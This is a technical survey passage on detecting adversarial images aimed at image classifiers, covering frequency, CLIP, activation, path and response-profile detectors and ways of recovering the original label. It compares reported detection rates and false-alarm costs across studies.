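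SRNet, a neural network for steganalysis, did much better. At the same false positive rate, it caught 93% to 95% of adversarial images from four attacks, although Bonnet and colleagues had trained it only on FGSM. It did worst against PGD, which fooled the classifier in 88.0% of attempts. SRNet missed 6.7% of those images, so 5.9% of all PGD attempts fooled the classifier and went undetected. These results are stronger evidence for the steganalysis approach than the MNIST experiment, which Bonnet and colleagues describe as a proof of concept with a rudimentary detector and tiny images.

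### Traces in the frequencies

Another approach is to describe an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies represent fine detail. The Fourier transform calculates each wave's strength (magnitude) and alignment (phase). A faint pattern scattered over thousands of pixels may be easier to find as extra strength in particular waves than in the pixels themselves.

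*SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 images from their Fourier magnitudes. It reached an AUC of 0.997 for FGSM and 0.979 for PGD. With the phases instead, it did little better than guessing. For a repeated version of FGSM, the lowest quarter of the frequencies alone gave an AUC of 0.54 and the highest quarter 0.59, but either of the middle quarters gave at least 0.98.

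This result contradicts the common belief that adversarial alterations are high-frequency noise. Later work suggests that no single frequency band works in every case. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequencies of the alterations depend on the dataset, with large differences between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that they also depend on the attacked model.

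The magnitudes were little help in detecting attacks that keep the alteration as small as possible, with an AUC of only 0.61 for DeepFool and 0.56 for Carlini-Wagner. Harder and colleagues had to examine the victim's internal layers to detect these attacks.

A Fourier transform measures frequencies over the whole image, so it cannot easily show that fine detail has appeared in a smooth patch of sky. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses Krawtchouk polynomials, wave-like functions that can concentrate on one part of the image. A secret key selects some of these functions, which makes it harder for an attacker who knows about the detector to work out what it measures.

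Wang and colleagues' results again vary with the victim model. On ImageNet, their detector was right for 97.3% of images when PGD had targeted a Swin-B network, but for only 81.2% when PGD had targeted VGG-16. The recall and precision they report imply false positive rates of about 3% for Swin-B and 20% for VGG-16.

### A detector built on CLIP

Most of these detectors learn from examples of attacks. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. CLIP is a model trained on many captioned images to give an image and a matching text similar vectors. People mostly use it to recognize what an image shows. Krakover and colleagues found that an image's vector also shifts when someone makes a change too small to see, and that the shift tends to go in a consistent direction.

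The A⁴D detector measures how similar each image is to ten fixed phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". To set a baseline, it calculates the ten similarity values for 200 clean images and standardizes them. It then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the ten values that varies most among the clean images. A new image's score is its position along that component. The method requires no network training and takes about 0.009 seconds to score an image on a graphics card.

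On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Krakover and colleagues compared A⁴D with a wavelet method, which estimates the noise in an image and also ignores the victim. They allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels for the attacks that take a budget. With a Wide ResNet as the victim, the AUCs were:

| Attack | A⁴D | Wavelet method |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.996 | 0.996 |
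| PGD | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Square (black-box) | 0.936 | 0.703 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.780 | 0.505 |
| DeepFool | 0.776 | 0.501 |

For FGSM, the much simpler noise estimate did just as well as CLIP. CLIP does better on the attacks that the noise estimate misses, but even there it is far from reliable. Krakover and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIP responds to noise, which the alterations from FGSM and PGD resemble, while those from Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool follow the edges of objects already in the picture. Results were also worse for another victim model, ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the AUC for Carlini-Wagner was only 0.63.

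The detector is only partly "zero-shot". It learns its weights from clean images alone, but the researchers chose the phrases by hand, based on how well they worked on a validation set, and used adversarial images to choose how to combine the values. The wording of the phrases matters a great deal, since "a noisy image" was almost useless for every attack even though it means much the same as the first phrase on the list. Anyone using the detector on medical scans or satellite images may therefore have to choose new phrases, and would probably need examples of attacks to do so.

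### FeatureLens and its 51 numbers

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) returns to hand-designed features but uses only 51, far fewer than SRM. Nine describe the image's frequencies, for example the share of energy in the middle band. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes across the image and in which directions. The last three measure the density of edges, the texture, and how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. A small conventional classifier makes the decision, and the best of the three tested was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

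For each attack, Yang and colleagues used 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 clean images. When trained and tested on the same attack, their XGBoost detector reached 99.75% accuracy for FGSM, 99.85% for PGD and 99.70% for Carlini-Wagner. It reached 99.50% on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. The frequency features, including the middle-band share, contributed most to its decisions, which fits the earlier finding of Harder and colleagues.

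The detector did somewhat worse on attacks it had not trained on. After training on Carlini-Wagner, XGBoost reached 89.8% accuracy on DAmageNet, but its AUC was still 0.993, so its scores must have separated clean from adversarial images almost perfectly, with the threshold in the wrong place. An owner might recover much of the lost accuracy by choosing the threshold from clean images, without examples of the new attack.

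Yang and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, but their test sets were balanced, so an accuracy of 99.70% means the detector flagged at most 0.6% of clean images. This is excellent, but false alarms could still outnumber attacks when attacks are rare.

The Carlini-Wagner result is hard to reconcile with the other studies. SRM, with 34,671 features, identified about 90% of images correctly, and both the Fourier detector and A⁴D had serious trouble with this attack. Larger images or a less careful version of the attack might explain some of the difference. The clean and adversarial images may also have been processed differently, such as by resizing or saving in another format, and the detector may have learned to recognize the processing. One could check this by sending clean images through the whole attack procedure with the alteration set to zero. If the detector flagged them,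 it would be responding to something other than the adversarial alteration.

*FeatureLens* proves that a linear rule can separate a clean image from its altered version if their features differ enough. But the rule in the proof is specific to that pair, and the same construction would separate any two images with different features. The proof therefore does not show that one rule works for thousands of pairs. The case for FeatureLens depends on its experiments and would benefit from an independent replication.

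### What the image can't reveal

An analyzer that examines only the image gives the same answer whatever the victim classifier, but whether an image is adversarial depends on that classifier. Suppose two insurers use the same analyzer with different classifiers, and an altered photograph fools only the first classifier. The analyzer gives both insurers the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them, and more training data would not help. Even an analyzer that extracted the exact alteration, as some recovery methods try to do, could not determine from the alteration alone whether the classifier's label had changed.

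How much this matters in practice depends on how often harmless changes resemble attacks. A phone may sharpen a photograph, and a messaging app may then compress it. These steps change many pixels slightly, but they aren't meant to deceive and usually don't affect the label.

The evidence on how detectors handle harmless changes to an image is mixed. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) describes an earlier detector, based on how well a model can reconstruct the image, as unable to tell random noise from attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless noise and compression can cause false alarms in their detector, a problem they reduced by adding such images to its training data. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), however, reports 96.4% accuracy for its detector on images with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is only one kind of harmless change, and compression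 may leave quite different traces.

Even a detector with access to the victim can mistake harmless noise for tampering. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) took a detector that reads the victim's layers and tested it on images with random noise that left the victim's label unchanged. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on clean images, the false alarm rate stayed near 5% for noise of up to 8 brightness levels but rose to 17.5% at 32 levels.

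Some detectors do not try to distinguish alterations that fool a classifier from those that don't. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measure the noise from a common attack such as FGSM, vary its statistics at random, and add noise with the varied statistics to half of the clean training images. They then train a detector to flag those images as adversarial. This prepares it well for unfamiliar attacks, and on ImageNet it reached an AUC of 0.993 for an attack it had not trained on. But because no step checks whether the altered images fool any classifier, the detector learns to recognize noise that resembles an attack, whether or not the noise has any effect. The same is true of A⁴D. Its phrases mostly describe damaged or manipulated images, and a grainy photograph from an old camera could fit several of them.

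This can help an investigator. In the insurance example, the customer made hundreds of altered photographs before one of them fooled the website. The failed versions are not adversarial inputs in the strict sense, but they are evidence of an attempt. An analyzer that looks only at the image may flag them too. The investigator has to run the classifier to find out which version changed the verdict.

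## What does the classifier's own behaviour give away?

An investigator who runs the victim classifier on a suspect image gets a label and a score for each class. With full access, the investigator can also record the activations, which are the outputs of the neurons in each layer. Some analyzers alter the image slightly and measure how the scores or the label change. Others compare the unaltered image's activations with those of clean images. Both kinds can give different answers about the same image for different victims, unlike an analyzer that examines only the image.

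### Squeezing the image

A clean photograph of a cat usually keeps its label after a little blurring, but an adversarial alteration depends on fairly exact pixel values. *Feature Squeezing*, by Xu, Evans and Qi, uses this difference to detect adversarial inputs. The analyzer runs the victim model on the suspect image and on simplified copies of it, then measures how much the class scores change. The simplifying operations, called squeezers, turn many slightly different images into the same one.

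One squeezer reduces the colour depth. An ordinary image file records each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. With 4 bits there are only 16 levels, spaced 17 apart, and the squeezer rounds each value to the nearest. If an attacker has raised a value from 103 to 107, both round to 102, so the change disappears. Rounding can also magnify a change, since 110 becomes 102 but 111 becomes 119. Some of the alteration survives, then, but it no longer matches what the attacker calculated.

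Rounding does little against attacks that make large changes to a few pixels. Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, works better against these attacks. On MNIST digits altered by an $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, rounding every pixel to black or white left the victim's accuracy at 0%. Median smoothing with a 3-by-3 window raised it to 59% or 67%, depending on which label the attacker wanted. A third squeezer averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

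The analyzer compares the two lists of class scores by adding up the absolute differences:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i |F(x)_i - F(x_{\text{squeezed}})_i|$$

Suppose the scores for two classes are (0.9, 0.1) on the suspect image and (0.2, 0.8) on the squeezed copy. Each score differs by 0.7, so the distance is 1.4. The distance reaches its maximum of 2 when the entire score moves from one class to another. With several squeezers, the analyzer uses the largest distance.

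Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean training images exceeded it, which required no adversarial images. Their best CIFAR-10 detector combined three squeezers and had a threshold of 1.1402, so it would flag an image with a distance of 1.4. The MNIST threshold was only 0.0029 because squeezing a clean digit barely changes the victim's scores.

A squeezer has to remove the alteration without removing what the victim needs to recognize the object. Reducing CIFAR-10 photographs to 1 bit per colour disrupts the scores of clean images so much that the threshold has to rise to 1.9997, and the detector then catches only 1.3% of successful attacks. Median smoothing with a 2-by-2 window catches 83.6%. Even the combined detector misses most FGSM images on CIFAR-10. In these tests, FGSM's alterations were two to three times as large in $L_2$ norm as those of the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner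 attack, and they often remained after squeezing.

Feature squeezing needs only the class scores, so customers of a cloud service can use it if the service returns them. With three squeezers, the victim model runs four times per image. A customer who receives only labels could still check whether squeezing changes the label, but couldn't adjust the threshold without knowing how much the scores change.

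### Attacking the suspect image again

Squeezing changes an image without aiming for any particular result. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense* (A²D), instead attack the suspect image and measure how much effort it takes to change the label. If the label changes unusually quickly, the image was probably adversarial already.

Training tends to move clean images well inside the decision boundary for their class. An attacker usually wants a small alteration, so the altered image often ends up just across the boundary, where another small alteration can change its label again.

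Zhao and colleagues checked this with CLEVER, a method that estimates the smallest change needed to alter an image's label. They used 100 test images from each dataset and found these average scores:

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats small FGSM steps, much as PGD does. Clean images were far more robust than adversarial ones, except for FGSM on CIFAR-10, where they were only about 1.4 times as robust. CLEVER is also far too slow for routine use, taking about 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 per CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card.

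A²D therefore counts the steps that an ordinary attack needs. FGSM is unsuitable because it always takes one step. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps searching for a smaller alteration after it has succeeded, so its running time is an unreliable measure. Zhao and colleagues chose four attacks. Three use the victim's gradients, including BIM, which the researchers stop as soon as the label changes. The fourth needs only the victim's labels.

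The simpler version of the detector learns from clean images alone. It calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the number of steps they need, then converts the count $\alpha$ for a new image into a Z-score:

$$z = \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Zhao and colleagues flagged an image if its Z-score, $z$, was below −1.28, which falsely flags about 10% of clean images if their query counts follow a normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, BIM needed an average of 65 queries to the victim to change the label of a clean image and 14 to change the label of an adversarial one. If the standard deviation for clean images were 20 (an invented figure), an image whose label changed after 14 queries would have a Z-score of −2.55, and the detector would flag it.

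The other version compares the new count with those of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, and takes a majority vote among the 100 closest. It needs examples of attacks, while the Z-score version did about as well without them.

With BIM as the test attack, the AUC for detecting each of the four attacks on ImageNet was between 0.97 and 0.98. On CIFAR-10, the AUC depended on the victim. For FGSM, it was 0.90 with one classifier but only 0.71 with another, which classified just 80.3% of clean test images correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clean images are also easy to attack when the classifier is poor, so their step counts overlap with those of adversarial images.

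The false-alarm rates are also less impressive than the AUCs. At one CIFAR-10 setting, the BIM version caught 93.0% of adversarial images but may have flagged up to 26% of clean ones. On ImageNet, it caught 95.2% of adversarial images and flagged 10.4% of clean ones.

The number of queries needed per image varies widely. On ImageNet, BIM averaged one query for an adversarial image and four for a clean one, while the attack that uses only labels averaged 143 and 451. Clean images take longer because they are harder to attack, and in most systems nearly all images are clean. The owner can save time by stopping the attack at the threshold, because if it hasn't succeeded by then, the detector will treat the image as clean however long the attack continues.

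A²D depends on attackers stopping near the boundary. Even an attacker unaware of the analyzer may go further, perhaps so that the wrong label survives compression. PGD with a large budget does this by design. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a second detector for images with large alterations. When an image lies just across the boundary, the shortest way back often leads to its original class, which some recovery methods use.

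### Distances between activations

An analyst with access to the victim model's layers can look for traces of an attack without altering the image. Each layer turns the image into a list of activations. The analyst can treat these as the coordinates of a point and measure how far it lies from the points for known clean images.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) uses the pattern of these distances. On a line, doubling the search radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours found. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^d$. In a space with many dimensions, most neighbours therefore lie near the outer edge of the search area, at almost the same distance. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) works backwards from the distances to estimate the number of dimensions:

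$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, with $r_k$ the largest. If the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing each by 4 and taking logarithms gives −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, so the LID is about 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.118 and the LID is about 8.5. The second LID is higher because the other neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. Only the ratios matter, so doubling every distance would not change the result.

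Adversarial images tend to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than clean ones. The usual explanation is that clean images lie close to a surface with relatively few dimensions, and an attack pushes the image off that surface to where its neighbours surround it less regularly. But an unusual clean photograph may also have a high LID, because it has no close neighbours and its distances to the nearest ones are almost equal. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem on ImageNet, where clean images lay relatively far from each other and the LID detector raised many false alarms.

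The detector calculates an LID value at each layer and takes their weighted sum. To choose the weights, it needs examples of both clean and adversarial images. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, argue that detectors of this kind need a broad sample of known attacks and often don't generalize well to new ones. For each new image, the victim runs once, and the analyzer calculates distances to reference images at every layer. This takes less computation than repeated attacks, but the analyst must be able to read the activations.

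LID has a more serious problem with images prepared on a substitute network, which attackers may have to use if they can't see the victim's weights. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective at distinguishing such images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found that its performance depends on how confidently the victim gives the wrong label. An analyst therefore can't assume that an attacker without access to the victim's weights will be easier to catch.

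Raghuram and colleagues designed JTLA, an alternative that also compares an image with its neighbours but needs no examples of attacks. At each layer, it finds the nearest clean images and counts how many belong to each class. Suppose the victim labels a photograph "cat", but most of its neighbours in the middle layers are dogs. JTLA calculates how unusual that count would be for a clean image with the label "cat", and how well it would fit each of the other classes. It then combines the results from all layers. The owner chooses an acceptable false positive rate, such as 1%, and uses clean images to set the matching threshold.

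### Checking one layer against the next

Ma and colleagues' detector, NIC, also learns only from clean images. They compare it to a protection for ordinary software in which a running program checks that its values are within the expected range and that each instruction follows a permitted one. NIC makes similar checks on a neural network, but its rules are statistical.

NIC first checks the activations one layer at a time. For each layer, it trains a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples without seeing any abnormal ones. If a new image's activations lie outside that boundary, NIC assigns the image a low probability of being clean.

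The second check looks at whether activations in consecutive layers fit together. An image may produce activations that are plausible in each layer but implausible in combination. Learning the combinations directly would be difficult, since one network in the study had a layer with 802,816 neurons. NIC instead attaches a small classifier to each layer. It keeps the victim's weights fixed and trains only the new output layer, which predicts the class from the features the victim has extracted by that point.

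For example, the classifier on an early layer might label a picture of a bird "bat", because both animals have wings. The classifier on the next layer might then correct this to "bird". That sequence could be common among clean images, while a change from "dog" to "bird" would be much rarer. NIC learns which pairs of predictions are normal in successive layers, and a final one-class model combines all the checks.

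Each check catches attacks that the other may miss. An attack with an $L_\infty$ budget changes almost every pixel slightly, which shifts many activations in the first few layers, so the single-layer check tends to work better. An $L_0$ attack changes only a few pixels. Most early activations stay normal, but the few that change can activate an unusual combination of neurons in later layers, which the second check is more likely to catch.

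Against attackers who knew nothing about the detector, NIC detected every image from the gradient-based attacks on three MNIST networks, with false positive rates between 2.5% and 3.8%. On CIFAR-10, it detected more than 90% of the images from each attack, with false positive rates of about 4%. On ImageNet, it detected more than 90% in most cases, but the false positive rate ranged from 7.2% to 14.6%, depending on the victim model. Ma and colleagues tested 100 adversarial images for each attack on each network, so small differences between the detection rates mean little.

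NIC was also tested on alterations that ignore the usual limits on perturbation size, such as darkening the whole image, covering part of it with a rectangle or adding black spots that look like dirt on the lens. It caught all of these on both MNIST and ImageNet. This is encouraging because real attackers often crop, mask and blur. But a badly lit, unaltered photograph might also produce unusual activations, so an owner should test the detector on such photographs before relying on it.

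NIC adds little running time because it reuses activations that the victim calculates anyway. The extra time was 3% to 4% for the MNIST networks, 8% to 9% for CIFAR-10 and 18% to 28% for ImageNet. Most of the work comes beforehand, when the owner trains several small models for every layer.

### Paths through the network

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) trace which connections in the victim model contributed most to the label it gave an image. They call these connections and their neurons the image's effective path.

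The analyzer starts with the output neuron for the predicted class and works backwards. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, ranks the products, and keeps the smallest set that supplies at least half of the neuron's value. Suppose an output neuron has a value of 0.70, and three connections contribute 0.36, 0.20 and 0.14. The first supplies more than half, so the analyzer keeps only that one. It then repeats the calculation for the neuron at the other end of that connection, and so on back to the first layer.

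Qiu and colleagues combine the paths of all correctly classified training images in a class to find out what is normal for that class. In LeNet, a small network for recognizing digits, the paths of any two classes overlap by about 50% on average. The digit 1, which has a distinctive shape, shares less with the others, while 5 and 8 share more.

The analyzer then calculates what share of a new image's path lies within the path of its predicted class. On MNIST this share was close to 100% for nearly all clean test images and lower for most adversarial ones. When an attacker makes the victim label a 7 as a 3, the image tends to use connections that real 3s do not.

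The second most likely class is another clue. For an adversarial image, it is often the original class, so the path leading to it looks fairly normal. A clean image has no such connection to its second most likely class. Qiu and colleagues therefore give an image a high score if the path to its most likely class is typical and the path to its second most likely class is not, and they flag images with low scores.

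On MNIST the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95. On ImageNet it was lower, at about 0.85 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, with BIM lower still at 0.82. A detector with an AUC of 0.85 is too weak to reject images automatically, but it could help an investigator decide which of several hundred images to examine first.

Qiu and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of a specific attack, but in the main tests they chose the weights for the different layers using a tenth of a pool of adversarial images from every attack. A separate experiment supports their claim better. They added attacks to the training data one type at a time, and the detector already did well on types it had not yet seen. The simplest version needed only about 100 training images.

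The method needs access to all the victim's weights and activations, and to the training images to build the class paths. Tracing the whole path took 1.4 seconds per image for AlexNet and 68 seconds for ResNet-50. But on AlexNet the last three layers were enough for most attacks, and tracing only part of the path cut the time for ResNet-50 to 0.83 seconds. Full or partial tracing would be fast enough for an insurer examining a claim, but too slow for a car identifying traffic signs.

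### Response profiles of vision-language models

When the victim is CLIP, its owner can take another measurement. The A⁴D detector uses CLIP to examine images aimed at other classifiers, but CLIP can also be used as a classifier. The owner writes a short description for each class, such as "a photo of a ship", and CLIP selects the one that best matches the image. An attacker can alter the image so that the wrong description matches best.

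In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare the suspect image with 70 other descriptions, or prompts, unrelated to the classes the victim has to recognize. The prompts cover animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attack that moves the image towards the wrong class may also change how well the image matches these prompts, in ways the attacker did not plan.

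The detector summarizes the 70 results in 43 numbers. Most of them describe how strongly the image matches each of the seven categories. Others measure whether related prompts produce similar results. For this, the detector takes the squared difference between two linked prompts' similarities to the image and adds up these differences over all linked pairs. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 add 0.0004 to the total, while 0.30 and 0.20 add 0.01, 25 times as much. The detector also measures how far the results are from those of clean images, and how much they change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast. This last measurement uses the same principle as feature squeezing.

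A small neural network learns to classify these profiles from examples of clean and adversarial images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on three datasets with three CLIP-style victims and five attacks, including Flow, which bends the image slightly rather than changing pixel values independently. When they trained a separate detector for each attack, the AUC was between 0.910 and 0.9995. Detectors trained on PGD alone had AUCs between 0.901 and 0.998 on the other four attacks. Some of these were clearly worse than before, such as the AUC for Carlini-Wagner with one victim on CIFAR-10, which fell from 0.996 to 0.904.

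Measuring the classifier's response to slight changes in the input improved detection most. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, the category measurements alone caught 74.1% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate. Adding this response raised detection to 88.3%, and the full set of measurements reached 92.9%.

This accuracy takes time, because the victim has to process the original image and three altered copies. The full detector needed about 29 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, compared with about 6 for a detector that uses only the victim's highest class score. On Tiny-ImageNet with one of the victims, the simpler detector had the higher AUC for four of the five attacks. But it was unreliable elsewhere, with AUCs as low as 0.58 on STL-10, another collection of photographs. An owner might therefore test the simple score first, and use the full profile only if the simple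 score proves inadequate on their own data.

### When the owner replaces the victim

A detector that reads activations usually stops working when the owner installs a new classifier. The new network may have a different number of layers or neurons, in which case the detector can't accept its activations as input. The detector can still fail when the sizes match.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, does not change the network's labels or scores. But a detector that has learned to treat a high value in position 17 as suspicious now receives a different neuron's value there. Separately trained networks can differ in far more complicated ways, even if they have the same design and are equally accurate.

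Some methods are less sensitive to changes in the network than others. Swapping neurons doesn't affect the distances between points, so it leaves LID values unchanged. Thorough retraining would still change them, and would probably make the old layer weights unsuitable. An effective path is a list of specific connections in one network, so it has no meaning in another.

| Analyzer | Access to the victim | What the owner must redo for a new victim |
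|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Class scores | Set the threshold from clean images |
| A²D (Z-score version) | Gradients, or labels alone | Count the steps needed to attack clean images |
| LID | Activations | Record reference activations, generate new attacks and fit the layer weights |
| NIC | Activations | Train the models for every layer on clean images |
| Effective paths | Weights and activations | Trace the training images again and fit the layer weights to new attacks |
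| Response profiles | Image and text vectors | Collect clean statistics, generate new attacks and train the small network |

An owner who updates the classifier every month may prefer feature squeezing because it takes less setup, even if another detector is more accurate. Setup matters much less to an owner who has to keep the same approved model for years.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to reuse part of an activation-based detector after such a change. The detector takes activations from four stages of the victim and converts each set into a list of 128 numbers. It then measures how similar the four lists are, uses these similarities to combine information from the stages, and calculates a single suspicion score.

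When the victim changes, GraphRectify keeps the part that combines the lists and calculates the score. It learns a new conversion from activations to lists, together with a correction that uses the old classifier as a guide. Both classifiers process the same image, and a small network $R$ compares their lists at each stage:

$$\tilde{v} = v_{\text{new}} + 0.1 \tanh\left(R(v_{\text{new}}, v_{\text{old}})\right)$$

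The output of $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. The result stays close to the new classifier's activations but moves towards a form that the old detector can use.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested GraphRectify only against attacks designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier, so GraphRectify has no published results for an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Under the attacks they tested, reusing the old detector without adaptation gave an average AUC of 0.299, worse than guessing, compared with 0.877 for GraphRectify. The 0.299 average is partly unfair to direct reuse because it includes transfers to a network of a different design, for which some of the conversions had random weights. But even between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two closely related networks whose stages match in size, direct reuse gave an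 AUC of only 0.444 in one direction and 0.311 in the other.

The adaptation still requires adversarial images made for the new victim. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far used only 1% of the available training data, building a new detector from scratch worked better on average than adapting an old one. The owner must also run the old classifier alongside the new one on every image, which roughly doubles the computation if the two are similar in size.

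An investigator may also need the old classifier because an adversarial photograph may not fool its replacement. Suppose a customer submits such a photograph in January, the insurer replaces its classifier in March, and someone questions the claim in June. The new classifier's scores for the photograph could stay steady under squeezing, and its label could be hard to change, just as for a clean image. To test what happened in January, the investigator needs the January classifier, so the insurer should archive each version along with the photographs it processed.

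## How can the original label be recovered?

Suppose someone alters a stop sign so that a car's classifier labels it as a speed limit. If a detector flags the image and the car discards it, the car won't follow the false speed limit, but it still has no signal to stop. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses this example to argue that some systems need the original label as well as a warning. Stopping at every flagged sign would not solve the problem, because an attacker could then alter a speed-limit sign to make cars stop in moving traffic.

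An analyst who can't modify the victim can try to remove the alteration and run the victim on the cleaned image, or can alter the image further until the victim's label changes. Owners who can modify the victim can also plant watermarks in it that help with recovery.

### What the recovery rate measures

The recovery rate is the share of adversarial inputs given to a recovery analyzer for which it returns the victim's original label. This rate usually depends on detection, because most recovery analyzers receive only inputs a detector has flagged.

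In the first section's example, a detection rate of 90% and a recovery rate of 80% gave 72% overall. Of 1,000 adversarial images, the detector would flag 900, and the recovery method would restore the original label for 720 of those. The other 180 flagged images would still have the wrong label, and the 100 that the detector missed would keep the attacker's label without warning.

Many papers report the victim's accuracy on cleaned adversarial images rather than how often cleaning recovers the original label. Accuracy compares the label after cleaning with the true label, so an image that the victim mislabelled before the attack usually counts as an error even if cleaning recovers its original label.

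### Rebuilding the image

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) cleans input images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Meng and Chen train it only on unaltered images, so it learns to rebuild what they have in common and tends to lose an attacker's alteration.

MagNet first uses autoencoders for detection. If $ae(x)$ is the rebuilt version of image $x$, the reconstruction error is

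$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p,$$

and the detector rejects images whose error exceeds a threshold. Another detector compares the victim's class scores for the two versions, much as feature squeezing does. If no detector rejects the image, MagNet's "reformer" replaces it with a rebuilt version, which the victim then classifies. As *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, the detectors are there to filter out large alterations, and the reformer to correct small ones.

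MagNet therefore gives no label to an image that its detectors reject, which leaves the car with the same problem. The published results are also hard to interpret as recovery rates, because Meng and Chen count an adversarial image as a success if a detector rejects it or if the victim labels the rebuilt version correctly. By this measure, MagNet handled 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images from the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack. But if the detectors rejected 60 of 100 images and the reformer corrected 34 of the other 40, the score would be 94% and only 34 images would have a correct label.

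An owner could run the reformer on rejected images too, but it may not work well on them. Raising the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack pushes the image further into the wrong class. As Meng and Chen raised this setting, the detectors became more effective and the reformer less so, which means the reformer does worst on the images most likely to be rejected.

Evidence on how well MagNet's reformer works alone is mixed. In one CIFAR-10 test, Meng and Chen removed the detectors and used low-confidence Carlini-Wagner images designed to fool both the victim and a different autoencoder. The victim labelled 90.5% to 94.1% of the rebuilt images correctly. But in a comparison that Morimoto and colleagues cite, an autoencoder like the reformer recovered the correct label for 73.1% of Carlini-Wagner images and 45.5% of FGSM images. The experiments used different classifiers and training,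 which may explain some of the difference.

Some attacks reduce MagNet's performance even when the attacker doesn't know MagNet is in use. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information for Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces* (2018) notes that MagNet is less effective when the attack minimizes the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes, than when it minimizes the $L_2$ norm. MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10, because it rebuilds every image it accepts and rejects a few by mistake.

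### Erasing pixels

An analyst can also erase some of the pixels and inpaint them, which means filling the gaps using the surrounding pixels. Zuo and Zeng (2021), in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, erased 5% to 15% of the pixels at random. They reasoned that the changed pixels in an adversarial image work together, so erasing some of them should disrupt the attack.

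Erasing alone would do too much damage. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the victim had classified correctly, it reduced accuracy to between 24.2% and 35.9%. Inpainting restored accuracy to between 90.5% and 96.6%. When Zuo and Zeng erased and inpainted Carlini-Wagner images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%.

This doesn't mean that the method recovered more than 90% of the labels, because Zuo and Zeng designed it for detection, where any large change in the victim's output is useful. If an attack turned a cat into a dog and the restored image came out as a frog, the attack would have failed to produce the attacker's intended label, but the analyst still wouldn't know the original one. Their detector examines 11 restored copies of each image, so a recovery analyzer could take a majority vote among the copies' labels.

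### Subtracting the alteration

In *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial Perturbations*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022) train a U-Net, a network that outputs an image the same size as its input, to estimate the alteration in an adversarial image $x'$. The recovered image is $x' - G(x')$, where $G(x')$ is the U-Net's estimate.

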